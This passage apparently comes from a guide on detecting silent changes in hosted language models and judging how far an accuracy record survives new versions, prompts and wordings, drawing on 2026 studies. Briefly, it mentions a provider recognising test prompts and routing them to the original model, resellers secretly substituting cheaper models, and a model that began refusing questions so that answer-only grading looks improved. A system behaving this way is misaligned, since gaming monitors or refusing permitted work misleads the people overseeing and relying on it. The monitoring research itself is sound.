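Suppose one token has the values −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in three June replies and −0.59, −0.60 and −0.61 in three July replies, so its average moves from −0.51 to −0.60. A second token's average moves from −1.21 to −1.10, and its June and July values don't overlap either. S is then (0.09 + 0.11) / 2 = 0.10. There are only 20 ways to divide six replies into a first and a second group of three. Two of these, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped, give an S of 0.10, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1,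 which is weak evidence of a change. With ten replies from each month, there are 184,756 possible divisions, and the same lack of overlap would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They gave some copies a little extra training, removed a fraction of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They also ran a **null comparison**, putting the same questions to an unchanged system twice to see how much its answers vary by chance. They scored each method by how often it gave a larger statistic to an altered copy than to an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

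Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and a test of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878. The margins of error overlap, so neither clearly scored higher overall. But at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions. Tracking also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra test needed about one in sixteen. Every method was poor at detecting LoRA, a light form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

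### What 189 endpoints showed

The researchers then sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token became roughly 2.7 times more or less likely, so they did not flag small changes.

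They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so there may have been only 35 separate events. They observed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, an average endpoint has about a 58 percent chance of at least one large change in a year.

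The rate varied widely by provider. Fireworks, which hosts other companies' models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years, while the average rate would have produced about six. This is good evidence that OpenAI's endpoints changed less often than most, although a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would still fit the data.

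Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, only partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own closed models, had one change between them in 9.7 endpoint-years, while the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but a user who rents it from a host also depends on the host's software, hardware and cost-cutting.

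No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers asked four of them about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

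### Methods that need only the text

Log probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 (23 percent) returned them. Users of chat websites usually see only text, but several methods for detecting a change work from text alone.

Model equality testing, which Gao and others developed, collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and tests whether the answers from two periods could come from the same distribution. It uses many tokens but gives only a weak signal. In Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.670 and would cost $146 a year.

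B3IT, the method in Chauvin and Lalanne's paper, gets more out of each token by choosing its prompts carefully. It looks for "border inputs", on which the model's two likeliest next tokens are almost tied. Suppose the model gives two tokens the scores z₁ and z₂. At temperature T, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice, the first token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

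If the scores are equal, p is one half. If T is 0.001 and an update raises the first score by just 0.01, the exponent becomes −10 and p rises to 0.99995, so a token that appeared half the time now appears almost every time. If the first score had already been ahead by 1, p would have been practically 1 before and after the same update, which would have had no visible effect.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints tested. B3IT later samples the same prompts again and compares the answers. Chauvin and colleagues tried it on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only methods.

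*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and tests whether these lists differ from an earlier set. It accumulates evidence across checks, so a weak signal can eventually raise an alarm. In trials it detected a new model version, compressed weights and different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6.

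A user who buys access through a reseller may also doubt that the reseller ever served the right model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test this by asking the reseller's endpoint to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they choose each item, so the researchers compare the endpoint's choices with those of a trusted endpoint. They also consider a reseller that sends only a share π of requests to a cheaper model. The frequency of each choice is then (1 − π) times the real model's frequency plus π times the substitute's, and detecting the substitution takes more requests when π is smaller.

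| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it detected in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of extra training; 0.1% of weights removed |
| Model equality testing | Longer answers to 25 prompts | $146 a year, hourly | Half the weights removed |
| B3IT | One token on border inputs | One-thirtieth of other text-only methods | About as much as methods that use log probabilities |
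| Stability Monitor | Short answers to fixed prompts | 800 requests per check | New version, compressed weights, new software |
| Choices from short lists | A trusted endpoint to compare with | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048 | Replacement by another model |

The results in the first three rows come from tests on the same set of small changes and are roughly comparable. The results in the other two rows come from tests on larger changes, so they do not show whether those methods would detect a small one.

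### Reports of drift under a fixed name

**Drift** is a measured difference in answers to the same questions between two dates or versions that is larger than the normal variation in an unchanged system's answers. Two studies from 2026 report drift under identifiers that should have kept referring to the same version, and one study is much more convincing than the other.

In a study of how question wording affects models' judgments of moral dilemmas, Huang compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, using the same identifier and access route across 768 matched trials. With reasoning switched off, one measure of the effect of option order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091. A measure of the effect of whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" stayed at −0.273. With reasoning set to low, the model's written reasoning shrank from 279 characters to none. The model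 also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary care.

The halved figure comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons also showed drops of 41 to 48 percent. To gauge normal variation, Huang gave two other Claude models identical prompts two to four weeks apart and got the same answer 97.5 and 98.8 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6 percent of the time over 3 to 14 days. Normal variation in one model is therefore a poor guide to variation in another, and Huang had no such measurement for Sonnet 4.6 itself. Even so, the refusals and the missing reasoning are hard to explain by chance. He could not identify the cause, which may be in the parts of the service that Anthropic does not promise to keep fixed.

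If a grader counts only the answers given, a system that starts refusing hard questions can appear to improve, so a record needs to count refusals separately.

The weaker report is Liu (2026), *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. Liu used a dated GPT-4o snapshot to judge another model's answers, and measured how far the preferences it instilled on one kind of task carried over to another. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concluded that an unannounced update was the only plausible explanation.

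There are other possible explanations. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have changed something itself. When he repeated the test on 27 June through a different service, the effect returned. He describes this in one place as a replication on the official API, and elsewhere says that he did not attempt one. The procedure also includes random choices, so eight results of exactly zero seem more likely to come from a program that never recorded the judge's verdicts than from a change in the judge's preferences. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result, with zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a data artefact. I would not count this study as evidence that OpenAI changed a snapshot.

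### From one day to the next on chat websites

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) studies the customs analyst's situation, in which the user of a chat website has no control over what runs behind it. Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations from Anthropic, Google and Mistral score 40 actions of US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms. He asked each chatbot twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026, and made the second request straight after the first.

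The two requests on the same day served as a baseline, with scores for presidential actions differing between them by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. From one day to the next, the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the list each day. Over the following 24 days, it grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's. Chatbots from different providers differed by more than that on the same day.

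Gradual drift was therefore small, but Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes. On six days between 18 and 24 September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end date of its training data instead of January. Its comments were 16 percent longer on those days, though its scores for presidential actions barely changed. After Mistral moved his account to a new version of its service on 27 September, Mistral's confidence in its scores for those actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments on them became almost three times as long. Mistral's release notes mentioned the migration, but at first the only sign in the chat window was a renamed option.

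The third change left no visible sign. On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. The share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3 to 8 percent at one effort setting and from 2.5 to 14 percent at the other. It went back to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast. But when he compared all the days before the release with all those after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. A grader who tested Opus 5 only on the first and last days of the month would have missed the episode and any effect it had on the answers collected during it.

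### How to read an alarm, or the lack of one

A monitor that tests every hour and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will produce about 438 false alarms a year on a system that never changes. To limit false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold in their field study, and Leshin's group accumulates evidence over several checks.

A true alarm shows that something in the configuration has changed, but not that accuracy has fallen. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues do not report whether the answers got better or worse after the switch. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same. After Mistral's migration, its chatbot agreed more with itself and with the other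 chatbots about presidential actions. Nobody has an answer key for the long-term effects of a presidency, so we cannot tell from this agreement whether the chatbot was right more often.

An alarm from a more sensitive method is weaker evidence that accuracy has changed. One step of extra training can shift the model's probabilities for what follows the letter "x" without changing any of the shipowners it names. After an alarm, the analyst should mark the date in her record and recheck a sample of ship questions. She should wait for the results before deciding whether to lower the grade.

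If a monitor reports no change, the configuration may still have changed in a way it cannot detect. A test on the API is weak evidence about a chat website with its own system prompt. A test of the first token can miss a change that only makes answers shorter, and a day-to-day comparison can miss one that the provider phases in over several weeks. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model.

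A system that hasn't changed can still become less accurate as facts change. A model without a search tool may have learned correctly that a company in Piraeus owns a particular bulk carrier. If the company then sells the ship, the model will give the same answer, now wrong, with the same probability as before.

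## Carrying a record over to a new version

When a provider announces a new version, the customs analyst needs to find out how much of her record of the old one still applies. Researchers have put the same questions to successive versions of a model, and in several of these studies the individual answers changed far more than the overall score.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The first well-known comparison was *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The researchers gave the same tasks to OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first results, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version of GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 percent of 500 primes and the June version 2.4 percent.

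Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had got worse. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argue that the model's habit of answering had changed, and that this looked like a loss of ability because the original test used only primes. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it gains in a long and expensive first round of training, from its behaviour, which developers often adjust afterwards.

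Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. A model that called every number prime would have scored 50 percent, so the March version of GPT-4 must have been doing more than that.

The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version seems to have been useful for numbers with an obvious factor, such as 16,450, and little better than guessing for the rest, so the June version was much less useful for checking ordinary numbers but almost as useful for hard ones.

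The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked both versions to think step by step, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June, and the June version labeled nearly 99 percent of the numbers composite. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 percent, so most of its advantage came from following an instruction that the June version did not follow. An office that had built its record with that instruction would have lost most of the accuracy it had measured, even if the new version could have done better with a different one.

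A new version can also seem to fail when its answers have improved. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's solutions that an automatic judge accepted fell from 52 percent to 10 percent with the June version. That version had put formatting marks around its code that kept the judge from running it. Once the researchers removed the marks, the judge accepted 70 percent. If the analyst uses a script to pick the owner's name out of each answer, she should read some of the new version's failures herself before counting them as errors.

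Chen and colleagues also measured how much the answers changed when they ran the same version twice. On a set of opinion-poll questions, GPT-3.5 changed 2.8 percent of its answers between two runs of the March version and 7.0 percent between two runs of the June version. It changed 27 percent between the March and June versions, so chance explains only a small part of the difference. The two same-version figures apply only to GPT-3.5 on opinion questions.

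### The same papers under twenty models

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, repeated this kind of comparison with much newer models and a task that depends on judgment. Guo had 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that chooses papers by peer review. The models reviewed the papers without web search between 8 and 15 November 2026, after the human reviewers had given their first ratings but before the conference had made its decisions. They filled in the official form and rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as acceptance.

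The table shows the results for two product lines on a main sample of 24 papers, minus a few that Guo excluded. Of the human reviewers' ratings for the same papers, 31 percent were on the accept side.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% |
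| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% |

Guo then registered a prediction and tested it on papers drawn at random. On 183 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 10 percent. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15 percent. No paper in either comparison moved from rejection to acceptance. Chance cannot account for these changes, because when Guo ran six of the models a second time on the main sample, between zero and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection.

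The prompt does not explain the gap either, because Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30 percent of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent of the main sample, while Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent. OpenAI's models were more consistent across generations, and none accepted more than 29 percent.

Guo also asked each model to place each paper on a scale from 0 to 100 against all the other submissions. On a set of 57 papers, the shares that the two Opus versions accepted differed by 44 points, but their placings had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Two runs of the same version on the main sample had a correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. The new version therefore had a very different threshold for acceptance but kept much of the old order, though less than a repeat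 run would have.

In an invented example, the old version scores five papers at 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and an office accepts every paper above 55. The new version ranks the papers in the same order but scores each one 20 points lower, so the office accepts one paper instead of three. If the office had accepted the top three papers instead of using a cutoff, it would have chosen the same ones both times.

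Guo tried such a rule, letting each Opus version accept the 30 percent of papers it ranked highest. The two versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 when Guo used their ratings. Two random selections of 30 percent of the papers would also agree on about 32. But the rule did not clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers' average.

Part of the fall came from what the newer versions wrote about the papers. Guo removed the ratings from the written reviews and had both versions rate the papers from the remaining text. Replacing the older version's text with the newer version's lowered the share of papers rated accept by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. In neutral rewrites of the reviews, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged that the paper's text supported 83 percent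 of the newer version's points and 87 percent of the older one's. If that check is sound, most of the additional weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed were real, and an editor could use its list while ignoring its verdict.

This is a preprint by one author, and it concerns judgments of quality, which have no answer key. Human reviewers also hardly agree with each other. Across 36,464 submissions, one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo has registered tests of how well the models predicted them. Until then, nobody can say whether Opus 4.6 was too generous, Opus 5.5 too strict, or both. Even then, the tests will measure how well the models predict a committee's decisions, which is quite different from how well they answer factual questions, such as who owns a ship.

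The analyst's questions do involve a threshold when the system's answers include a confidence level. Suppose she has found that answers marked "fairly confident" are right 95 percent of the time, and she lets those ships sail without a further check. If a new version used the phrase more freely, her rule would let more errors through, even if the system's answers were as accurate overall as before. Guo did not test this, but Vasilyev saw stated confidence drop after Mistral's migration, which suggests that old findings about such phrases need checking again.

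### When the order changes too

The order survived fairly well between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, but it does not always. In Guo's main sample, the placings of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna had a correlation of only 0.10. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, offer a simple model of what can go wrong. They write the score that version v gives to an item x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

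Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, b_v is the version's general leniency, and g_v converts the total into a score. If only b_v changes, every score moves in the same direction and the user can adjust the threshold. If the weights change, some pairs of items swap places. Two items with equal old scores may now have different ones, so no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order, and the user has to score everything again. If g_v becomes nearly flat, almost every item gets the same score and the user should stop relying on the scores.

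Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models on research proposals derived from conference submissions. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while Gemma 4 was perhaps slightly stricter than Gemma 3. Newer judges are therefore not always harsher, contrary to a common belief that Guo's results might seem to support. The set of proposals in the top 30 percent changed by 37 percent for Qwen and 39 percent for Gemma, although some of that change would probably also occur between two runs of the same version.

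Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the proposals in its top group were not in version 3.1's top group. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone reading a few of its reviews would probably have noticed nothing wrong. Its scores did not collapse in this way when the researchers had it review computer code, so testing it on code would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

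One proposed check takes about 200 requests and is run before a new version scores anything important. The user has both versions score a set of items of known quality. The user first checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether the ranking of the items has changed by more than it does between two runs of one version, and finally whether only the general level of the scores has moved.

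### Negative flips

The same distinction between totals and individual answers applies to plain questions of fact. A **negative flip** is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose two versions answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
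| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version answers 20 more questions correctly than the old one, but it misses 50 that the old one got right, or 5.6 percent of the old version's correct answers. It could not have missed more than 80 of these, because it made only 80 errors in total. So two versions that both score highly on the same questions can differ on only a small share of them.

Negative flips matter because people learn where a source is dependable. After a year, the analyst may have stopped checking the system's answers about Greek bulk carriers because they were always right. A flip there is more dangerous than an error on a subject she still checks, and a higher overall score doesn't reveal it.

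Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, while 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Negative flips, where a right answer became wrong, therefore made up between 4.2 and 8.2 percent of the questions. The lower limit is the net loss in accuracy, which would be the share of negative flips if no wrong answers had become right. The upper limit would be reached if no wrong answer had been replaced by another wrong answer, in which case 4.0 percent of the questions would have been gains.

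Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted flips directly for updates of small open-weight models. The table gives some of their results. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and MATH is a set of harder math problems.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Old right answers lost |
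|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MATH | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |

The first two rows describe the same update. Qwen2.5 answered only about 41 percent of the exam questions correctly, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses that a new version would have no reason to repeat. It answered about nine in ten of the word problems correctly, and its successor still got nearly all of those right. The analyst's old record of 92 percent is closer to the second case, although she cannot assume that correct answers about ship ownership will carry over as well as correct answers to word problems did.

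One way to separate luck from lasting change is to ask each question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really improved. He put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to each version ten times, took the share of right answers p for each question, and calculated

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff,

where S_diff is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how much each version varied between its own runs. He counted a change as reliable if this index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. In practice, a question had to gain or lose at least two right answers out of ten.

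Accuracy rose by 2.8 points between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Qwen3 did reliably better on 15.3 percent of the 2,000 questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent. The median shift on these questions was nine answers in ten, so a typical one went from almost always right to almost always wrong, or the reverse. Cacioli also tested the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but his counts of improved and worsened questions are inconsistent.

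For the Llama update, he also compared the repeated runs with a single run of each version. Of the 329 questions whose result changed in the single runs, a quarter showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single runs also missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed. A grader who asks each old question only once more will get a fair idea of the new total but a rough list of which results changed.

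### Predicting which answers will go wrong

If users could tell which correct answers an update was likely to make wrong, they could check only those. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates and six tests. They tried the new model's confidence in its answer, the old model's confidence, and several measures of how far the two models' probabilities differ on the same text. They scored each by how well it ranked negative flips as riskier than other questions. A score of 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

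No single measure worked best on every kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was the best measure, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions' probabilities more often added useful information, but not for every update. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one alone.

The scores of 0.82 to 0.85 cover only questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. For a new ship, the analyst doesn't know whether the old model's answer was correct. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, only somewhat better than guessing. Most of their measures also need access to a model's probabilities or internal workings. All the models they tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a large commercial model may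 have many times more.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. In three trials, measures that compare the two versions caught 27 to 31 percent of the negative flips. But going back to the old model also discards answers that only the new one gets right. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, did not change in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. They picked the measures after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

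### Is a newer version at least as reliable?

Someone might still argue that the old version's record sets a minimum for the new one. On this view, developers release new versions because they are better, so if the old version was right 92 percent of the time, the new one will be right at least that often, even if individual answers change. The 92 percent rating can therefore stand until testing raises it.

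Public tests support this argument well. Sheng and Lu report 30 changes in accuracy for five updates within the same model family, of which 29 are gains and one is a loss of 0.6 points. If the analyst knows only an update's name, she should expect it to do better on a well-known exam.

Her own task may be different. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human assessors' grades. They used the same two methods for every version in a family. One asks directly for a grade, and the other has the model work through a list of questions about the passage.

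The share of grades that exactly matched the human ones fell in 22 of 68 comparisons between consecutive versions in the list. Four updates on the 2019 set of queries show how much the results varied.

| Update | Direct grade | List of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
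| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |

Chance variation was small where the researchers measured it. Across three runs of each Gemini Flash version, the shares had a standard deviation below 0.1 points.

Yu and colleagues report a regression rate of 28.0 percent for the move to GPT-5 Mini with direct grading. They describe this as a share of the judgments that the older model got right, but that cannot be correct. Across both sets of queries, accuracy fell 21 points, from about 58 percent to about 37, and losing 28 percent of the older model's right judgments would lower accuracy by at most 16 points. The figure makes sense as a share of all judgments, which would mean that the newer model got wrong nearly half of the judgments that the older one got right.

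Some of these losses may be threshold shifts like those in Guo's study. With direct grading on the 2019 queries, exact agreement with the human grades fell 15 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but the correlation between the model's grades and the human ones rose slightly, from 0.535 to 0.547. The newer model still tended to give better passages higher grades. An office that only wanted the best passages might have noticed little difference, while one that relied on the exact grade would have had to reset its rules.

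Small updates seem to be safer. Under direct grading, the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash lost only 2.3 percent of judgments. This is a reason to give an old record more weight after a minor release than after a new generation. But the version number alone doesn't show that a release is minor, since the collapse Zhang and Yang reported occurred between Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, which are the same size.

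The floor argument can also fail when the new version gives more correct answers. Suppose the old version, asked who owns each of 100 ships, names an owner for 80, gets 74 right, and answers "don't know" for the other 20. The new version names an owner for all 100 and gets 84 right. Its score on a test that counts right answers is ten points higher, but the share of its statements that are true has fallen from 92.5 to 84 percent, and the analyst receives 16 false names instead of six. A source grade applies to the statements a source makes, so the new version deserves a lower grade unless it marks its doubtful answers in a way the analyst can use.

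A new version can also improve overall while getting worse in one subject. Cacioli found that Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. Developers usually announce an average over many subjects, which may not reveal a loss in the one the analyst is asking about.

The old 92 percent is therefore a reasonable first guess about the new version, but it doesn't guarantee that the new version will do as well. She can improve the guess by putting her 400 checked questions to the new version, after checking that the registers still list the same owners. This would show her the new total, some of the flips and any change in how often the system declines to answer. She would then choose a carry-over weight to set how much the old answers still count. If the provider still offers the old snapshot, she can keep using it in the meantime for ships that are about to sail,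 since her record describes that system.

She should use her own prompt for this test. Two offices that moved from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have reached opposite conclusions about the update if one had asked for a direct grade and the other had used the list of questions.

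## Carrying a record across prompts, personas and settings

Suppose the provider doesn't change the customs analyst's model for a year, and an office in another port wants to rely on her 92 percent. The officers there word their questions differently, some of them begin by saying who they are, and they pay for a cheaper setting with less reasoning. Even if they copied her setup exactly, some of the model's answers could still differ from the ones she got, because they also vary by chance.

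### Asking the same question twice

The same request can produce different answers because the software normally picks each token partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes it pick the most likely token every time, which removes most of this variation, though small differences in the server's arithmetic can still change the answer.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct responses by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the ratio was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI serves, and 0.09 for a local copy of Llama 3.1 8B. In 30 runs, that would be about seven distinct responses from the first model and three from the second. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new response.

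These figures overstate the problem for a grader. A text counted as different even if only one word changed, and the prompts included requests for gardening advice and haiku, which have no right answer. Huang's repeat tests are a better guide because they compared the answers themselves. Most of those answers stayed the same.

Chance variation does not make a record misleading, because the analyst's 92 percent already averages over the luck in 400 answers. But it hides something she would like to know. Let p be the probability that the system answers a particular question correctly. One system might have p = 1 for 92 percent of ships and p = 0 for the rest, while another has p = 0.92 for every ship. Both score about 92 percent when she asks each question once. If she asks the second system three times, at least two of its answers will be right with probability

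p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.98.

With the first system, she would stay at 92 percent however often she asked. To tell the two systems apart, she has to ask some questions twice. The probability that one answer is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p), which is zero for every ship with the first system and 14.7 percent with the second.

### Asking it in other words

A model calculates its answer from the exact tokens of the question, so a new wording changes the calculation even if the meaning stays the same. If a question asks for a shipowner and the model gives two names nearly equal probabilities, the wording may determine which one it answers with.

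Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from four public sets, two factual and two mathematical, and had GPT-4.1 mini reword each one several times. They discarded rewordings that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change of meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs of original and reworded questions agreed with the automatic checks 92 to 98 percent of the time.

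The researchers then calculated four accuracies for each model. The table shows these accuracies for GPT-4.1 on three of the sets: SimpleQA (short factual questions with one right answer), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

| Accuracy | What it measures | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Questions right in the original wording | 38.3% | 76.3% | 94.4% |
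| Average | Share of right answers, averaged over the wordings | 37.4% | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Any right | Questions right in at least one wording | 49.2% | 85.7% | 96.5% |
| All right | Questions right in every wording | 25.0% | 58.5% | 84.6% or 88.1% |

Someone who tested only the original wording of the mathematics problems would report 94.4 percent accuracy, while a user who phrased them in other ways could expect about 90.5 percent. The paper gives two different figures for the share of problems answered correctly in every wording, and they differ by five problems out of only 143.

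SimpleQA is closer to the analyst's work, and the average there fell by less than a point. Yet GPT-4.1 failed on at least one rewording of at least a third of the questions it had originally got right, either by answering wrongly or by not answering. It also correctly answered at least one rewording of a fifth of the questions it had originally failed. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, as they can between two versions. The small model Qwen3 1.7B is an extreme case. On TruthfulQA it scored 16.9 percent both on the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result across wordings, but the two results differed on 23.1 percent of the questions.

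Faghih and colleagues set every model to choose the most likely token and attributed the remaining spread to the wording. That attribution is safer for the models they ran themselves than for GPT-4.1, which they reached through OpenAI's API, because Nicholson found that the API's outputs varied even at temperature zero. Repeating the original wording as many times as there were rewordings would show how much of GPT-4.1's spread is chance. Adding wordings can never lower the any-right figure or raise the all-right figure, so either figure means little unless the grader reports how many wordings were used.

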